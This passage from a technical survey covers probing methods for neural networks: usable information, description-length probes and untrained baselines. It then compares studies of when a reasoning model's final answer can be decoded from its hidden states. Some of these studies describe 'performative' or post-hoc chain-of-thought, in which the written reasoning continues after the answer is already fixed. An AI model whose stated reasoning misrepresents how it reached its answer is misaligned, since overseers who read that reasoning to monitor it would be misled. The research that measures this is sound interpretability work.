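For the running example, a natural choice of $c(h_t)$ is the current symbol. At step 8, a state that retains all the evidence contains 0.463 nats of information about $Z$ and the symbol alone contains 0.164, so the gain, which is the contribution of memory, is 0.299 nats. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that changing the labels and changing the representation are equivalent controls, as long as the control is random.

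Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain for BERT, a language model, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, the probe on BERT's states beat one on fixed word vectors in only five of them. The gain was 0.16 bits in English and −0.13 in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, because the word can be recovered from BERT's state. The measured gain was sometimes negative because the probe on BERT's states fell further short of its optimum than the probe on word vectors did, so even the strongest available probe is limited by its training data.

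Their own theory also implies that if every input produces a different set of hidden states, those states hold exactly as much information about $Z$ as the input does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network. Similarly, if a recurrent network's state is different for every possible history, its decodability curve under perfect probes would match the ideal observer's at every step, even if the network had never been trained.

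The choice of probe depends on the claim. A claim that the network has lost $Z$ requires the strongest probes available. To show that the network has put $Z$ into a readable form, the experimenter needs a limited family of probes, chosen in advance and kept the same at every step, because success with a strong probe isn't enough evidence. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how easy information is to extract, but they don't attempt this themselves.

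### Usable information

The usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, also called V-information, is one such measure. For a family of probes $\mathcal V$, the formula is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_t\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h_t),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h_t)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\ln f[h_t](Z)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it has a property that mutual information lacks, which is that computation can increase it.

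Suppose a sequence's symbols are independent and equally likely to be a or b, and $Z$ is A if the first two are equal and B if they differ. A state that stores these two symbols as separate numbers, $+1$ for a and $-1$ for b, determines $Z$ completely, so the mutual information between the state and $Z$ is $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats. But no weighted sum of the two numbers helps to predict $Z$. The best logistic probe therefore gives A a probability of 0.5 for every sequence, and the V-information for linear probes is zero. If the network then multiplies the two numbers and stores the product at the next step, the V-information rises to 0.693 nats, while the mutual information stays the same.

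At a single time step, V-information therefore measures how much of the information about $Z$ the chosen family of probes can read. The values are in nats, so an experimenter can compare them with the ceiling from the ideal observer. Values from different steps are comparable only if the family, including any limit on weight size, is the same at every step. The definition also assumes the best probe in the family, which would take unlimited data to find, so it does not account for how many sequences a probe needs.

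### Description length

Another measure is based on the number of sequences a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they need. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey it.

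The online code pays indirectly. Sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a way of training it, and divide the $N$ sequences into blocks ending at $n_1<n_2<\dots<n_S=N$. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block, use it to encode the next one, refit on both, and so on. With $K$ classes the total length is

$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2K-\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}}\log_2p^{(j)}\big(z_i\mid h_t^{(i)}\big)$$

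where $p^{(j)}$ is the probe fitted to the first $n_j$ sequences. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

In an invented example with 800 sequences at step 8, a probe fitted to all the data reaches a log loss of 0.22 bits per sequence on each of two networks, but one network encodes $Z$ in a form that is easier for a probe to learn.

| Bits for sequences | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–200 | 201–400 | 401–800 | Total |
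|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 50 | 15 | 25 | 46 | 88 | 224 |
| Hard to learn | 50 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 330 |

An ordinary score after training would show no difference between the networks. Sending the labels using only their base rates would take 705 bits. If the receiver had the final probe from the start, sending them would take 176 bits for either network. Finding the probe accounts for the remaining 48 bits for one network and 154 for the other.

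The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2p_w\big(z_i\mid h_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after fitting. The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. It is larger for a probe that needs many exact weights than for one whose weights can stay imprecise.

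Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech control on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. On the word vectors below ELMo's recurrent layers, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), so selectivity was negative. The online code was still longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the first recurrent layer, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the same ELMo layer, it cut the probe's hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

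Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of ELMo's two recurrent layers by accuracy changed with the probe's random seed, but their ranking by code length was the same for all five seeds.

In a per-timestep analysis, code length measures how hard the probe is to learn as well as how well it predicts, and it requires no hand-picked limit on the probe's size. But it also grows when the evidence is weak. In the running example, describing the labels of 800 sequences takes about 516 bits at step 4 even with the ideal posterior, compared with 171 at step 8. A shorter code at later steps therefore doesn't by itself show that the encoding has become simpler. The number of bits needed to find the probe (48 or 154 in the cases above) is a better guide to that. Every step must also use the same number of sequences, since more labels take more bits.

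### Baselines from the inputs

A probe on the current observation $x_t$ shows how much of the score requires memory. In the running example, the current symbol alone allows an accuracy of 0.80 from step 4 onwards. At step 4, that equals the ceiling, so no probe on the hidden state can do better. At step 8, the ceiling is 0.94, and a score above 0.80 shows that the hidden state holds information from earlier symbols.

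A probe on the raw input history (all symbols so far, concatenated) shows whether the network has done more than store its inputs. It should belong to the same family as the probe on the hidden state, because an unlimited probe on the raw history would always match or beat one on any hidden state. In the running example, the log-odds of A is a weighted sum of the symbols, so a logistic probe on the raw history at step 8 reaches the ceiling of 0.94, which a trained network can't beat. High linear decodability of $Z$ here therefore shows that the network kept the evidence, but not that it added the evidence up.

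The comparison is more informative for a variable such as whether two symbols are equal. The loss of a logistic probe on the raw history stays at the prior level of 0.693 nats, however much data the probe is trained on. If the same kind of probe succeeds on the hidden state, the network must have combined the two symbols.

In natural text, the raw history is long and rarely repeats, so a probe trained on it may fail for lack of data. A bag of words, a summary of surface features or the states of a smaller model can replace it as the probe's input. Some studies of answer probes plant a signal of known strength to test whether the probe could have found the information if it had been there.

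### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture and inputs as the trained one, but random weights. If a probe scores equally well on both, the score can't be attributed to training.

Probes on untrained networks are often surprisingly accurate. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained layer had much lower selectivity, 20.6 against 31.4, so it probably relied more on recognising words. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov got 95.7 per cent on a randomly initialised version of ELMo and 97.8 on the trained first layer, but the online code was much longer for the random version, at 294 kilobits against 192.

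Both studies kept the trained word vectors, so they tested only what training had added in the layers above. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, which tests what training added to the whole model and gives a baseline that is easier to beat. A report should state which weights were random.

The baseline mattered most in Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained reinforcement learning agents on tasks that need memory. In one task, the agent starts near a cue object, such as a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. In another, it must find an invisible path by trial and error, and any step off the path returns it to the start. Some agents received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for seeing new things.

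In the corridor task, the bonus raised the share of episodes in which agents chose correctly from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 92 per cent with a GRU and 98 per cent with an LSTM, both standard recurrent networks. One explanation is that exploring gave the agents a better memory of the cue. Malegaonkar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before testing this with logistic probes on the hidden states from 200 replayed episodes, split by episode. They used three controls, scored here by AUC.

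| Control | Cue in the corridor task | Path in the invisible-path task |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | about 0.50 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Current observation only | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 0.94–1.00 | 0.55–0.60 |

The shuffled-label control showed no sign of leakage. The current observation contained almost no information about the cue, so decoding the cue required memory. Untrained networks already had that memory, and probes decoded the cue from them almost perfectly.

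Without the bonus, the trained GRU and LSTM scored 0.928 and 0.876, slightly below the range for untrained networks, and the agents were guessing at the junction. Without that comparison, the scores would look like evidence that the agents had learned to remember the cue. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the agents had the memory but failed to use it. That fits the data, but training may have had no part in forming the memory.

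With the bonus, the scores rose by 0.048 and 0.086, which only brought them back to the range of the untrained networks. One of the predictions couldn't be tested because the baseline was already close to the maximum score.

The invisible-path task left more room for the probe's score to improve. The probe predicted whether a neighbouring tile that the agent had already tried was on the path. The display partly reveals this, so a probe on the current observation scores 0.58, and only a score above that level counts as evidence of memory. For one architecture, the bonus raised the success rate from 17 per cent to about 62 per cent but the probe's AUC by only 0.016. With two trained networks per condition, the probe results are rough, but they do not support the idea that the bonus works by improving what the hidden state encodes.

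### Why random networks retain their inputs

Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the untrained score to "classic reservoir behavior". A reservoir is a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and its users train only a linear readout, which is in effect a probe. The simplest version has no nonlinearity:

$$h_t=Wh_{t-1}+u\,x_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}W^k u\,x_{t-k}$$

where $W$ is a random matrix, $u$ a random vector, and the state starts at zero. An input from $k$ steps ago is still in the state, multiplied by $W^ku$. For random weights, these vectors point in different directions, and up to $n$ of them are independent in a network with $n$ units. As long as the sequence has no more than $n$ inputs, a linear probe can pick out any one of them and cancel the rest. Nobody had to train the network to remember anything.

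An input's trace in the network fades over time. If $W$ shrinks a vector by a factor of 0.95 at each step, 8 per cent of the trace remains after 50 steps. With a factor of 0.8, about 0.001 per cent remains. But even a faint trace may be readable, because a simulated network has almost no noise, standardising the activations can magnify small differences, and identifying one of two cues takes only one bit. The probe will miss the faintest traces if the penalty on large weights is strong or there are few training sequences. Adding a little random noise to the states before fitting is a simple test of whether a score depends on faint traces.

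If each unit in a nonlinear reservoir adds a constant and passes the sum through a curved function, some activations will contain products of past inputs. With enough units, a linear probe may then be able to tell whether two recent symbols were equal, which it can't do from the raw history. An untrained network can therefore be a stricter baseline than the inputs, and a probe may decode a variable from it even when that variable requires some computation. In another example, Kuo and colleagues decoded beliefs from untrained recurrent layers.

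Training can therefore be credited only with a difference that random weights don't produce. One possible difference is how long the information lasts. Decodability in a random network usually falls as time passes after the cue, so if training has built a lasting memory, the trained and untrained networks' curves should separate at long delays. This test requires a delay at which the untrained network fails, and the corridor task had no such delay. It also requires several untrained networks, because random weights vary in how much they retain.

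Training can also affect what a network discards. An untrained network stores relevant and irrelevant inputs alike. In the running example, it would retain the uninformative opening about as well as equally old evidence about $Z$, while a trained network may retain the evidence and lose the opening. Probing for both the opening and the evidence can therefore reveal learning even if $Z$ is equally decodable from the two networks.

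Trained and untrained networks may also differ in how stable their code is. In the linear reservoir, the direction that carries a cue changes from $W^ku$ to $W^{k+1}u$ at every step. For a large random matrix with no built-in tendency to copy the old state, successive directions are close to perpendicular, so the temporal generalization matrix would show a narrow diagonal. A square block in the trained network's matrix would then suggest that training had stabilised the code. GRUs and LSTMs carry over part of each old value by design, so their matrices may already contain a block before training, and the experimenter has to compute the matrix for both the trained and untrained networks.

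## When a reasoning model's answer becomes decodable

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. If a probe can predict the answer at the start of that text, the reasoning that follows may have little effect on the answer. The reasoning is more likely to have produced the answer when a probe can predict it only at the end. Results from 2026 differ on which is typical. In some studies, the answer is decodable before the first word of reasoning, and in others only a few words before the model writes the answer.

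### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The probes' target was the letter the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct.

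They used prefixes cut off at random points to train attention probes, which pool the hidden states of all tokens so far. This let one probe per layer work anywhere in a trace. On 528 held-out MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was 88 per cent accurate, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on a single token's state reached 32 per cent, and an attention probe trained on random labels scored 28 per cent, about chance.

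Boppana and colleagues conclude that no single token reliably holds the answer at arbitrary positions. Training may also have contributed to the linear probe's failure, because the researchers used the learning rate and penalty that suited the attention probe for both probes. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored 25.5 per cent on the same activations with a learning rate 100 times smaller.

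They also take the random-label result as evidence that the attention probe doesn't compute the answers itself. But random labels of this kind can only reveal leakage.

They compared the probe with two other ways of reading the answer early. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning off, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also showed the partial reasoning to a second language model, the monitor, and asked it to name the option the first model was leaning towards, without solving the question itself, or to reply that the text gave no indication.

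On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing although its activations already show a confident answer.

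The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained only on MMLU, and their average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS. Poor transfer could make an answer seem to appear late when it is only hard for these probes to decode. This is unlikely to be the main reason for DeepSeek-R1, since forced answering needs no training and its accuracy rose just as gradually. Poor transfer may have mattered more for GPT-OSS, because forced answering was right more often than the probes when the two methods disagreed.

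The answer may be decodable early on MMLU mainly because DeepSeek-R1 can answer most of these questions without reasoning. Probes on the model beat chance even while it was still reading the question. The monitor was told not to use its own knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how well an outside observer could predict the final answer from the question alone.

An early answer can also change. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model's text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. On a history question, by contrast, the probe gave the final answer more than 90 per cent confidence from the start, while the model went through all four options three times.

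In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 changes of direction (such as corrections and second thoughts) per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither jumps in the probe's confidence nor changes of direction in the text consistently came first. The results varied with the model, the questions and the size of the window they examined.

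The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both sets of questions, while the GPT-OSS probes were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues used this confidence to stop the reasoning early, ending the trace when the probe's top-class confidence first reached a threshold and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95 per cent kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Their headline figures are savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with "similar accuracy".

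Good calibration across all positions doesn't guarantee good calibration at the stopping point. An ideal observer that is 95 per cent confident when it first crosses the threshold would be right 95 per cent of the time. But a noisy probe tends to first cross the threshold when its error raises its confidence, so the accuracy at the stopping point is the figure to trust.

### Answers that appear only at the end

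Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a probe on 12 tasks that passes a single token's state through a small nonlinear adapter of rank 256 and feeds the result to the model's own output layer. They fitted one adapter per layer for Qwen3-32B and for a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

In one task, parity, the model had to determine whether a row of digits contained a target digit an even or an odd number of times. With one digit left to count, the probe's probability for the final answer was 0.51 in both models, where 0.5 is chance. Immediately after the last digit, it was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

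The prompt contains all the digits, so it determines the answer from the start, but the models can't compute that answer without intermediate reasoning. When Xu and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, accuracy on parity was near random. Accuracy was also near random on a task about whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph, where the answer became decodable only once the model had traced a complete path. In parity, each further match flips the answer, so even a correct running count may predict the final answer poorly until the count is complete.

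On questions that rely on knowledge or common sense, including MMLU, the same kind of probe found an early signal. Xu and colleagues describe it as a coarse "gist" because the probe was less accurate than the model's immediate answers on almost all tasks, but an imperfect probe would also produce that gap. They also used the signal to decide when to skip the reasoning, having Qwen3-32B answer directly when the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2 per cent of common-sense questions, 12.4 per cent of MMLU questions, 1.2 per cent of GPQA questions and no parity problems, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

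The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports that the correct answer becomes decodable only late in the reasoning, even on knowledge questions. It tested Gemma-3-27B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with each question cut down to two options, and used regularised linear probes to predict the correct option from single tokens. Probe accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of the reasoning, then rose slowly, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten.

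The probes were trained to predict the correct answer rather than the model's own. That can't explain the near-chance scores, because the model was right 86 per cent of the time. Sample size is a more serious concern. With three-fold cross-validation, each probe took roughly 5,000 activations as input but had only about 333 questions to train on. That was enough data to decode the strong signal at the end, but it might not have been enough for a weaker one.

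The study also covered only the last 100 tokens of traces that averaged 260, so it has no measurements from the prompt or the early reasoning, where Xu and colleagues found their signal. The layout of the text also affected when the answer could be decoded. The probes could decode the answer earlier with a second prompt, which instructed the model to pick an answer first and then work out a probability for it.

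### A sharp point of commitment

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the change with forced answers before they trained any probe. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the first token of its eventual answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

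$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

Every curve has a largest rise, so the evidence for a sharp commitment is how much larger that rise is than the second largest. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS, it was typically 4.6 times as large. With pure noise over 100 sentences, the ratio would be about 1.2.

Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, the boundary came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. They may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This excluded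 the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

The text after the boundary influenced the answer less than the text before it. On competition mathematics problems, Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, and gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95 per cent of cases. When they instead cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent.

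They then trained attention probes on recent sentences to distinguish three stages: no answer yet, a provisional answer, and the final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on held-out mathematics problems, the probe signalled a final answer too early in 6 per cent of traces and at exactly the right sentence in 27 per cent. The median delay was 9 per cent of the trace. These probes predict whether an answer has settled, but not which answer it is. Their labels come from forced answering, so the probes can't independently confirm that the model has committed to an answer.

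A forced answer also isn't quite the same as a decision, because the added phrase prompts the model to answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise measures the model's preference among a fixed set of answers, and finds that this preference usually settles before the text reveals the answer.

### The option about to be named

The imminent-mention confound arises because a model writes the names of the options it is weighing. Just before it writes "Ben", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word. If Ben is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer will succeed there, even if the model has determined only its next word.

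Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two explanations by fitting probes for two targets at the same position. In their main task, a synthetic one called DecisionDepth, the model follows rules or clues to choose one of several candidates, and the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 per cent of 1,040 problems with its thinking mode off but when asked to explain itself. The probe's accuracy at the prompt was at chance, which suggests that an immediate answer would have been a guess.

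Han and colleagues took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate in the correct solutions, as long as the right candidate had not yet appeared. In an invented example where the answer is Cora, the token might be the one before "Ben" in "Ben fails the second rule". The probe targets are $M$, the candidate about to be named (Ben), and $F$, the final answer (Cora). These always differ at the chosen positions, so a probe can't score well on $F$ just by decoding the next name.

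The probe gives each candidate $k$ a score

$$s_k=(Ux)^{\top}(Va_k)$$

where $x$ is the normalised hidden state and $a_k$ is the model's own vector for the candidate. The matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce both to four numbers, so the probe has only 20,480 weights. Han and colleagues fitted it separately for the two targets, using the same five-fold split.

### Why the two targets have different nulls

The null is the score a probe could get without the information of interest. The final answer $F$ is equally likely to be any of the $K$ candidates, so its null is $1/K$. The candidate about to be named, $M$, is never the right one at these positions, so a probe could score $1/(K-1)$ by ruling out the right candidate and guessing among the rest. With five candidates, the nulls are 0.20 for $F$ and 0.25 for $M$. Averaged over problems with different numbers of candidates, they are 0.186 and 0.234.

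The higher null for $M$ is strict, because a probe would need to decode the final answer to avoid it. A probe with no information would score only about $1/K$ on either target.

Han and colleagues define the emission gap as the difference between the two scores after subtracting each one's null:

$$\Delta=\big[\text{Acc}(M)-\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]-\big[\text{Acc}(F)-\tfrac{1}{K}\big]$$

with the nulls averaged over problems.

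| Model and task | Problems | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The probe almost always predicted which candidate Qwen3.5-4B was about to name, but scored only slightly above the null on the final answer. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because only 61 had a suitable position before the answer's first mention. Han and colleagues therefore used a broader set of positions for the puzzles, including some after the text has named the answer.

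The gap also appears before the last layer, where the state has to support the next word directly. Neither target was readable at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, but by layer 20 the probe's accuracy was 0.906 for the next mention and 0.212 for the final answer.

The final answer became decodable shortly before the model wrote it. Probe accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell back to 0.389 two tokens after. Someone who looked only at the last few tokens could easily mistake this rise for the moment of decision.

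The state may still contain information about the final answer despite the score of 0.221. With 353 problems, the standard error is about 0.021, and Han and colleagues required a score three standard errors above the null, so any score below about 0.25 would have counted as undetected. In a broader set of 883 positions, some of them after the answer's first mention, a score of 0.232 against a null of 0.187 passed. The score exceeded the null by 0.035 in the strict set and 0.045 in the broader one, so the different results may be due more to sample size than to position.

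### Planted signals and larger probes

A low score could also mean that the probe is insensitive. To test this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to every hidden state, at full strength and at two lower strengths, and refitted the probe. This is a positive control, since a working probe should find information that is known to be there.

| Final-answer accuracy on DecisionDepth | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
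|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| One tenth | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| About one thirtieth | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| Nothing planted | 0.221 | 0.240 |

The probe detected the planted signal at a tenth of the full dose in both models. If the networks encoded the final answer in the same way as the planted signal, its natural strength would be below a thirtieth of the full dose in Qwen3.5-4B and between a thirtieth and a tenth in Llama. But the networks may encode the answer differently, and the planted signal is especially easy for this probe to detect because it is one of the candidreate vectors that the probe compares with the state. On the logic puzzles, the probe detected the full dose but scored 0.177 at a tenth of it, barely above the null of 0.173, so its failure to find the final answer there is less informative.

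A planted signal can also help an experimenter avoid reporting a false null. Han and colleagues tried to decode the eventual answer to MMLU questions from the end of the prompt. Their first probe failed to detect even the planted signal, perhaps because the options were too similar in meaning, so they discarded that attempt and gave each of the four option positions a fixed code. The new probe detected a planted answer in 88 per cent of cases at one tenth of the dose, but its accuracy on the natural states was 0.266, where chance is 0.25. This null result is better supported, but it covers only one layer, one position and one kind of code.

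Larger probes were no better at reading the final answer on held-out DecisionDepth problems from the model's states before the explanation began. Across four probes, from a very simple one to a neural network with 6.3 million parameters, training accuracy rose with probe size from 0.300 to 0.959, while held-out accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the null of 0.176. The extra capacity went into memorising the training problems. Because the test used only these early states, it doesn't show what a larger probe would find just before a wrong candidate's name.

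### Where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with thinking mode on. They fixed the analysis in advance and used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues, which pooled all the reasoning so far. For each position in the reasoning, $M$ was the first option letter in the next 64 tokens, and $F$ was the letter of the model's final answer. They tested every position where $M$ and $F$ differed, in 467 new questions.

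Both the next mention and the final answer were decodable, but the final answer was much easier to decode. At layer 22, accuracy exceeded the baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 0.230 for the next mention and 0.628 for the final answer. At layer 31, the margins were 0.173 and 0.576.

$M$ is harder to predict than $F$ because it changes during a trace, while $F$ stays the same. Even a predictor that always gave the best single letter for each question would be right only 57.7 per cent of the time on $M$. The size of the difference between the two gains therefore can't be taken as a difference in stored information. $F$ still has the larger gain when each is divided by its largest possible value, with 0.868 for $F$ and 0.324 for $M$ at layer 22.

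Several further checks suggest that the probe was detecting which answer the model favoured. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. At positions before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, accuracy on the final answer was 0.402 above the baseline. Copying the last letter mentioned would have gained only 0.175. So the imminent mention can't explain why this model's final answer is readable early on MMLU, although being readable early doesn't show when the model decided.

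### Probes that failed to train

To find out what reversed the order, Han and colleagues planned to test two models on both tasks with the same attention probe. Both attempts on DecisionDepth failed. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 next-mention probes reduced their training loss. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each of the two layers ended with a higher training loss than it started with. The next-mention probes' final losses were between 1.80 and 1.91 nats, above the roughly 1.79 nats for uniform guessing. The final-answer probes did learn, with losses between 1.00 and 1.64 nats.

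Han and colleagues had decided beforehand not to draw results from probes that failed to train, and they reported none. If they had computed the accuracies anyway, the next mention would probably have looked undecodable. Yet their much smaller probe had decoded it with 97 per cent accuracy in the same Qwen3.5-4B, on the same task, though with thinking mode off and at the token just before the name.

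Training loss helps distinguish this failure from a true null. In the capacity test, the largest probe reached 96 per cent on its training data but scored at chance on new problems, so the optimiser was clearly working. If a probe's training loss never falls below that of guessing, its failure isn't evidence of a null. A null is convincing only if the probe trains, recovers a planted signal, and has enough data. Even then, the null applies only to that kind of probe.

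The same caution applies to Boppana and colleagues' results on smaller models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1. Probes at some layers decoded the answer early, while probes at many other layers failed. The researchers suspect that this reflects unstable training rather than a real difference between layers.

### What could reconcile the findings

The studies differ in several ways at once:

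| Model and questions | What the probe reads | Positions | When the answer is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | All tokens so far | All | From the start |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | All tokens so far | All | Gradually |
| Qwen3-32B, parity | One token | All | After the last count |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro | One token | Last 100 tokens | In the last 40 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | One token | Before a name, and near the conclusion | A few tokens before it is written |
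| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | All tokens so far | Where the next letter isn't the answer | Before any letter appears |

The task is the best-supported explanation, because some studies varied it and kept the rest fixed. Xu and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of probe on two tasks, and found that the answer became decodable late on parity but that a signal appeared early on MMLU. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted linear probes at the last token before the reasoning in five instruction-tuned models with up to nine billion parameters. The probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. An answer therefore tends to be decodable early when the model could have given it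 without reasoning.

Some calculations, however, can be decoded before the end. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that linear probes could read the carries in addition problems at the last token of the prompt, and did so slightly better there than two thirds of the way through the written working. A carry is only one part of the answer, and the model may still need the written steps to combine the parts.

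Whether an answer is decodable also depends on the probe. An attention probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answers and a linear probe barely could, although the linear probe's training settings leave some doubt about the size of that difference. A comparison across studies also suggests that the choice of probe matters. Han and colleagues applied an attention probe to a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, but showed it only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its accuracy was 29.4 per cent, while always choosing the most common letter would have scored 26.7 per cent. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which saw the whole prefix, averaged 64 per cent on the same model and benchmark. Its curve stayed flat until late in the trace, so its early accuracy must have been well above 29 per cent. The answer may have been readable mainly from the question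 or the first tokens, which a 64-token window soon excludes. Differences in prompts, layers and discarded traces could also have contributed.

Han and colleagues set aside another result from that experiment because a control failed. The probe identified the option the model was about to mention with 0.794 accuracy, but a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.426, well above the expected one third. Models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order, so the null for the next mention on ordinary multiple-choice questions has to account for that order.

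Single-token probes can work at early positions, as Cox and colleagues' results show. Two features of their design probably helped. Their probe had to work at only one position, so it didn't matter whether the network's encoding changed later. Their labels were also meanings, such as "plausible" and "implausible", rather than option letters, and the order of the options was random. One direction in the activations can represent "implausible" on every question, but to predict the letter, the network or the probe must also combine that judgement with the order of the options. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) also reports that linear probes can predict a similarly simple label, whether the model will call a tool, before any visible reasoning.

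The late results are the most exposed to the imminent-mention confound. The answer to a parity problem becomes decodable when the count is complete and the model can write the answer next. In the Gemma-3-27B study, accuracy jumps in the last ten tokens before the answer. Neither study fitted a probe to a second target to separate the model's decision from its next few words. The two may also coincide, particularly in parity problems, where the model has no answer until it finishes counting.

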